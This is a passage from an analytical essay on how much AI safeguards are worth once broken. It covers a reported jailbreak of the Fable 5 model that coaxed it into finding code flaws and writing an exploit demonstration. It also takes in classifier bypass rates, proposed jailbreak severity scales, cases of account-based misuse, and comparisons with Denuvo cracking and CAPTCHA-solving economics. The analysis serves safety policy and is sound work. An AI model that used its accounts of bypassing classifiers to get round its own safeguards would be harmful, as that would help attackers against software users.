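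About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it withdrew the order, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, but it had also reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the account of Lutnick's letter to the company in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable 5's return is therefore weak evidence that the new classifier alone solved the problem.

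### Whether the margin held

Anthropic believes the margin worked because the Amazon technique got into the buffer of probably harmless requests but did not reach the dangerous capabilities behind it. To support this, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws that Fable had found. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the exploit demonstration.

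These tests are the company's own, but they have some outside support. In their letter, the security professionals named GPT-5.5 and a Kimi model among those that can review code in a similar way. Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report, and according to Willison (2026), she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be the most useful endorsement if the center had published it, but the public version is Anthropic's paraphrase.

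One problem with Anthropic's view is that its own categories don't clearly place the breach inside the margin. When the company explained the margin on 30 June, it gave finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which lies beyond the margin. Its later list rates finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk and overlapping considerably with the margin. The same list rates exploit development as high-risk, and the Amazon researchers got one exploit demonstration. The breach therefore went at least partly past the margin if judged by the type of request, though it was trivial if judged by what an attacker gained. Anthropic judges by the attacker's gain, which is reasonable, but a safety margin defined that way is no longer a fixed distance from a fixed boundary.

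The demonstration was also too easy to show how far the technique could go. Suppose Fable can find 100 flaws in some large program and Haiku can find 20, and the test code contains five of the easy ones. Both models find all five, so the comparison can't show whether the same wording would also have got Fable to find the other 80. Testing that would require using the bypass on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can detect. The Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities. This may well be true, but weaker models matching the results on easy flaws doesn't prove it.

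The bypass also exposed a weakness that a wider margin can't fix without significant drawbacks. Anthropic lists repairing code as a benign use but partly blocks finding flaws in code, and a model can't repair code without finding some of its flaws. The classifier therefore had to treat the two kinds of request differently even though they could produce much the same information. Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix this, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

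Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that no filter could block the technique, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. This filter disrupts more legitimate work than a filter on nerve agents, because programmers routinely ask for code repairs.

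The 99% figure comes from a static test of one technique that the company already knew about. If one attempt in a hundred gets through and attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help with a cyberattack, which would make repeated attempts less useful.

A blocked user also gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws. If the tests are right, the new classifier barely reduced what an attacker could do with the Amazon technique as reported. It would help by stopping the same wording from working on harder flaws, where Fable's extra ability matters.

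Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, is harsher, writing that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks was "bypassed within days". That is accurate for the outer edge of the safeguards, which a plainly worded request got past. But Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The search described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found none in July either. The same safeguards can have a cost margin of nearly zero for minor intrusions and a large one for broad access, a difference that a single number for how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak would hide.

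### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. In July, Anthropic drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale adds up scores for capability gain (what the attacker gets beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A finding that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0.

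By Anthropic's account, the gain from the Amazon technique was zero, so the finding would be informational. If an official judged the gain small but real, the other three scores would also count, and discoverability would be near the maximum because a request that easy to stumble on is effectively public. Sacks and Anthropic would still disagree under this scale, but they would know that they disagreed only about the size of the gain, which they could test.

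Anthropic can raise the score but can't lower it. For example, it can raise the score if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

Capability gain is measured against existing tools, so it changes over time even if the model and the jailbreak don't. Finding Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 now. Those tools are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). A jailbreak that unlocks something unique today could therefore score zero within a year without anyone fixing it. What the classifiers should block also changes when rivals release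 better models, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block only the vulnerability finding that other widely available models can't easily match.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026, is close to Anthropic's scale. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it helped write the draft. The Forum grades four qualities from 0 to 3:

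| Quality | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it throughout | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
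| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope determine the severity half of the rating, and the two measures of ease determine the likelihood half. Capability gain also limits how far the other measures can lower or raise the rating, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but adds little can't reach the top rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practice. It is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

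A common scale would help, but it doesn't settle who does the scoring. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding a low capability gain. The June dispute was partly over that judgment, and the developer claiming zero gain had its product offline at the time. Giving an outside tester access to both the jailbroken model and the weaker models would mostly solve this problem.

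### Misuse on record

The severity scales rate what a jailbreak could do. Kumari writes in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, rather than by the technique. The Amazon finding had no known consequences. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

Developers have documented misuse of deployed models, but the attackers in these cases went around the filters instead of breaking them. The Center for AI Safety reports that by early July 2026 Anthropic had accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of trying to extract Claude's abilities through nearly 29 million exchanges, in addition to the three that copied Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. If the count is right, Anthropic's bans and tracing did not stop someone from collecting answers in bulk.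 The count can't show how much these safeguards slowed the collection, because it is unknown how many more answers would have been collected without them.

In April 2026, another group gained unauthorized access to the restricted Mythos model itself, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. The main safeguard on Mythos is the limit on who can use it, so the group then faced much less protection than a Fable user does. Semafor reported, from a single source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had also gained access to Mythos. Unlike the April breach, this remains a suspicion. Anthropic answered that officials had not raised the suspicion when they discussed the Fable jailbreak, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China.

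Neither case involves a jailbreak, so they provide little evidence about how long a classifier would hold up against a criminal who needed to beat it. They do suggest that some attackers find it easier to get another account or someone else's login than to jailbreak the model. Reasonably strong classifiers would explain why these cases involve account access instead of jailbreaks, but so would developers detecting account fraud more easily.

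Records of misuse include only the cases somebody noticed. Ten detected cases could come from about 11 attackers if the developer catches 90% of them, or from 1,000 if it catches 1%. The Amazon bypass became public because the company that found it was large, had a stake in Anthropic and could reach the White House. A criminal who found the same wording would have had good reason to keep it secret.

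Deterred attackers are just as hard to count. Someone who gives up a plan after three refusals leaves the same log as a student whose three clumsy questions were refused, and someone who never tried because of the filters' reputation leaves no log. Safeguards could therefore prevent a great deal of harm while the only effect the developer sees is complaints about over-refusal.

Anthropic now keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should let it search past traffic once it learns of a new technique. If an attack is distinctive, that search could reveal earlier unnoticed uses. For the Amazon technique, it would mostly turn up programmers asking for help with broken code, and Anthropic could not tell from the logs alone which of them meant to exploit the flaws rather than fix them.

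## Copy protection and CAPTCHAs: broken safeguards that still raised costs

AI developers can't count the attackers their safeguards deter, but the deterrent effect of two older technologies is easier to estimate. Economists can estimate how a video game's sales change after pirates break its copy protection, and anyone can look up the price of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Attackers have been publicly breaking both for more than a decade, yet publishers still pay for copy protection and websites still use CAPTCHAs.

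### When one copy is enough

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, and every licensed player contained keys to it. In October 1999 a few programmers released DeCSS, a program that could decrypt the discs. The studios couldn't switch to better encryption without making new films unplayable on existing players, so DeCSS worked on future DVDs as well as those already on sale. DVD sales kept growing for years afterward, but that growth is weak evidence about the damage because people were replacing their video cassettes during the same period.

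In 2002 four Microsoft researchers made a general argument of this kind. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for the networks and technologies people use to share digital content, from file-sharing programs to copied discs and emailed passwords. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology-policy blog, summarized their argument in three steps:

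1. Nobody can stop file sharing as long as people want to share files.
2. Copy protection therefore has to be perfect, because a single unprotected copy is enough for everyone who wants one.
3. There is little hope of protection strong enough to prevent that single copy.

The blog calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". Pessimists about AI safeguards reason in much the same way about universal jailbreaks.

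Later events mostly support Biddle and colleagues if the purpose of copy protection is to keep pirates from ever getting a copy. But publishers use it to earn money, and none of the three steps in their argument depends on when the first unprotected copy appears.

### What a few weeks of protection are worth

Publishers add Denuvo software to PC games to stop people from altering them, which also stops people from removing the games' copy protection. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, a large online store for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Because few publishers release sales figures, he estimated revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after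 release*.

The method depends on pirates' timing being close to random. If they cracked the best games fastest, Volckmann would have been comparing hits with flops. TechSpot reports that he found popularity, price and genre did not predict how soon pirates cracked a game, so he could treat the date as largely a matter of luck.

WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives his estimates of the revenue lost over a game's lifetime:

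| When pirates break the protection | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none |

For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, the first six weeks of protection are worth about $7.5 million, the next six about $2.5 million, and any after that almost nothing.

The figures are consistent if a crack costs a game about a fifth of its remaining revenue. KitGuru reports a loss of around 19% in each week after release. If a crack at six weeks costs 5% of total revenue, about a quarter of that revenue would come after the sixth week.

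Press accounts disagree about what Volckmann's 15% average measures. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue across the sample. heise online's *Games* reports that cracked games earned 15% less on average in their first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. Both are large effects for a technology that pirates kept breaking. However, both figures are estimates from reviews and player counts, and a crack could change who writes reviews without changing sales by the same amount.

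Copy protection also burdens paying customers, as AI filters do when they over-refuse. Players have long complained that Denuvo slows games down. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* reports that the average frame rate of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* rose by 15% on one powerful computer when a cracking group removed Denuvo and a second protection program. RSM's *Studie* mentions research suggesting that players also rate games with Denuvo lower.

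Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and several large publishers do remove it after the launch period. Publishers can drop it then because a game's sales fade on a fairly predictable schedule. Few AI developers could set a similar removal date, since a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is just as useful in its second year.

### A margin of weeks that became hours

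Until recently, crackers had to take apart Denuvo's protection in each new game, which could take months. At the end of 2025, pirates developed a bypass that runs underneath Windows and feeds Denuvo false readings, leaving the game mostly intact. The bypass takes much less work to adapt to a new game, and TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that it cut the wait from weeks to hours. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem*, one of the biggest releases of early 2026, within hours of its launch. Maruccia later reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that every PC game known to use Denuvo had a working crack or bypass, apart from a few virtual-reality titles.

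Before the bypass, measuring Denuvo by the time crackers needed would often have given a safety margin of weeks or months, backed by ten years of data. That measurement was accurate for the method crackers were using but did not predict the faster one. A developer who reports how many hours red-teamers needed has the same problem, usually with much less data.

*Resident Evil Requiem* nevertheless sold five million copies in five days, according to Maruccia (2026), *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*. Those sales don't show that the bypass was harmless. Capcom, the game's publisher, makes about half of its sales on PC. If half of the five million copies were for PC and piracy had reduced PC sales by 20%, Capcom would have lost about 600,000 sales and the game would still have been a hit.

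The bypass also puts pirates at risk, because they have to switch off important Windows security features to use it. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* warns that hundreds of thousands of computers could end up with these protections turned off. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for download, at first refused to distribute the bypasses because of this risk, but began doing so after their developers removed some of the riskier requirements.

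Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, has regained some time before its protection is cracked. GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* (2026) reports that an updated version in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* resisted the usual bypass at first. An improved bypass appeared at the end of October, and reports of a full crack followed in November. Crackers cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. If Volckmann's estimates still apply, even three or four weeks without a crack would have saved most of the revenue at risk.

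Irdeto has also tried to make cracking legally risky. On 14 September it sued voices38, an anonymous cracker, over at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). DenuvOwO, the group behind the bypass, then reportedly disbanded, probably because of the lawsuit. Voices38 replied that "everything will continue as normal" and has kept releasing cracks. A court let Irdeto request account records from three companies, and Valve, which runs Steam, handed over data on seven accounts. IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reports that Irdeto still couldn't identify voices38 by late November and asked for 90 more days.

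Few people have the skill and patience to remove Denuvo completely, so one of them giving up could help Irdeto as much as a technical improvement. But each of them supplies cracked games to everyone else for free. Tom's Hardware expects others to replicate DenuvOwO's work fairly easily, since the group relied on common open-source tools.

### Attacks that cost a tenth of a cent

Once someone cracks a game's copy protection, others can copy the game without repeating the work, whereas a spammer has to get past a new CAPTCHA for every account or comment. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied CAPTCHA-solving services that resold both automated solving and human labor, at prices as low as $1 per thousand. They argued that CAPTCHAs could increasingly be judged in purely economic terms.

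Prices were much the same two years later. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) describes an operation that charged clients 70 cents to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved and told workers to expect 35 cents to $1. At ten seconds per CAPTCHA, a thousand take about 2.8 hours, so workers would earn roughly 13 to 36 cents an hour. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated accounts and spam as long as people would work for so little.

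That conclusion is right about prevention, but a tenth of a cent per comment can still put some spammers out of business. If posting a thousand comments costs $1, a spammer who earns 50 cents from them loses money, while one who earns $5 gives up a fifth of his revenue and continues. A CAPTCHA therefore removes the attackers who gain least from each attempt and has almost no effect on someone who needs a single account for a valuable fraud.

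Motoyama and colleagues seem to have valued CAPTCHAs for raising attackers' costs. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes a conclusion that describes them as a "low-impact mechanism that adds friction to the attacker's business model". This friction reduces the need for heavier defenses, which are more expensive for the site and more annoying to legitimate users. But according to the same passage, such measures "simply work less efficiently over time".

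By 2023, bots were better at CAPTCHAs than people. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), in which 1,400 participants solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs, reports human accuracy of 50% to 85% and bot accuracy of 85% to 100%, mostly above 96%. Bots were also faster on every type except one that asks users to pick out images, where both took about 18 seconds. Human accuracy on distorted text was measured by how often participants agreed on the answer, so it may understate how often individuals were right. Even so, passing a CAPTCHA is no longer much evidence that a visitor is human.

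Machine solving also removes the minimum price set by wages. A person has to spend several seconds on each CAPTCHA, but a program's running cost can keep falling. Making the puzzles harder doesn't restore the balance. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) observe in *Dazed & Confused* that CAPTCHAs have become increasingly difficult for both bots and humans.

CAPTCHAs now cost honest users far more than they cost attackers. At 20 seconds each, a thousand CAPTCHAs take people 5.6 hours, worth about $56 at $10 an hour, while a spammer pays a service $1 or less to solve them. Sites presumably keep CAPTCHAs partly because users bear that cost and partly because even a weak obstacle stops the crudest programs.

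Governments could try to raise the price of CAPTCHA solving by acting against the services that sell it. CITP Blog's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* expresses doubt that they can do this effectively, and notes that a higher price would also prevent some legitimate outsourcing.

### A thousand attackers and two prices

A safeguard's value after someone breaks it depends partly on how much that break unlocks. DeCSS made every DVD copyable, whereas a Denuvo crack unlocks one game and a solved CAPTCHA gets a spammer through once. The value also depends on who would have attacked and how much harm each attacker would have done.

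Suppose 1,000 attackers each want a jailbreak for one project. Of these, 400 have less than $60, 450 have between $60 and $1,000, 130 have between $1,000 and $10,000, and 20 have more than $14,000. If safeguards raise the price of a jailbreak from $60 to $14,000, the number who can pay falls from 600 to 20. That increase is roughly the gap between FAR.AI's cost for the cheapest model it broke and its lower bound for the models it couldn't break.

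In the first version of the example, each buyer steals $5,000. In the others, each buyer has some chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 billion, and further catastrophes add nothing. If that chance is q and n attackers can pay, the expected loss is

$10 billion × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

| Outcome for each attacker who can pay | Expected loss at $60 | Expected loss at $14,000 | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
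| Steals $5,000 | $3.0 million | $0.1 million | 97% |
| Causes a catastrophe for certain | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| 10% chance of a catastrophe | $10 billion | $8.8 billion | 12% |
| 1% chance of a catastrophe | $10 billion | $1.8 billion | 82% |
| 0.01% chance of a catastrophe | $580 million | $20 million | 97% |

Each theft adds to the total loss, so the loss falls in proportion to the number of thieves. The higher price probably cuts losses by more than 97%, because someone who expects to steal $5,000 won't spend $14,000 on the tools unless he can reuse them. When the harm is a single catastrophe, pricing out 580 attackers doesn't prevent it if any one of the remaining 20 is sure to succeed.

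In the 1% row, the higher price avoids about $8.2 billion in expected losses, roughly 2,800 times as much as in the theft example, so it is an excellent investment. But it still leaves an 18% chance of a $10 billion disaster, which a government would have good reason to find intolerable.

Sharing makes all the results worse. Suppose each buyer has a 5% chance of posting the jailbreak online, and nobody patches it. With 20 buyers, the chance that at least one posts it is 64%, and then all 1,000 attackers have it for free. In the theft example, the expected loss is about $3.2 million, against $5 million at the old price, so the higher price avoids only about 35% of the loss. This calculation illustrates Biddle and colleagues' argument. The developer of a hosted model can limit the damage by patching quickly, but the studios couldn't do that in 1999, and the developer of an open-weight model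 can't either.

### Jailbreaks compared with cracks and spam

Bulk misuse of AI, such as fraud and spam, most resembles the abuse that CAPTCHAs limit, because each message earns little and the harm grows with volume. But spammers pay for each CAPTCHA they get past, while an attacker pays for a jailbreak once and can reuse it. To impose a recurring cost, as CAPTCHAs do, developers have to detect misuse and close accounts.

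What an attacker gains from a cyberattack loses value over time, as a pirated game does, but instructions for a chemical weapon don't lose value in this way. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, attackers who can first exploit a flaw after four months can reach only about 6% of the original targets. The delay helps only if defenders know about the flaw and use the time to patch it, whereas a game publisher earns its launch revenue without further help from the safeguard's designers.

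A common reply to the catastrophe example is that a jailbreak is only the first step in a severe misuse project. A pirate has what he wants once the game runs, but someone building a weapon needs many answers, most of them correct, and then has to obtain materials and do physical work that the model can't do for him. These requirements lower q and move the project toward the bottom row of the table, where raising the price avoids nearly all the expected loss.

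The reply is strong when the steps are hard to repeat and the model makes mistakes. It gets weaker as models improve, since the best jailbreaks reduce the strongest models' accuracy very little, and an attacker can ask again if an answer looks wrong. The attacker also doesn't need a new jailbreak for every step.

An attack that takes many steps gives the developer many chances to notice the attacker. In the earlier example of a project that needs 50 answers, the developer detects and stops about 92% of attackers. If q would otherwise be 1%, that detection rate cuts the risk from the 20 buyers from 18% to below 2%. This assumes that a detected attacker can't open another account or move to a cheaper model.

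The example also gives all attackers the same chance of carrying out the project, which is probably wrong. People with $14,000 to spend may have more skill, better equipment and more patience. If the 20 richest each have a 1% chance and the 580 who can no longer pay each have a 0.001% chance, raising the price lowers the risk only from 18.7% to 18.2%, because nearly all of it comes from people who can pay either price.

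Clymer and colleagues' safety case instead assumes that the main danger is novices who can't manage the project without a model. If a model supplies the skill they lack, the people deterred by a high price would account for much more of the risk.
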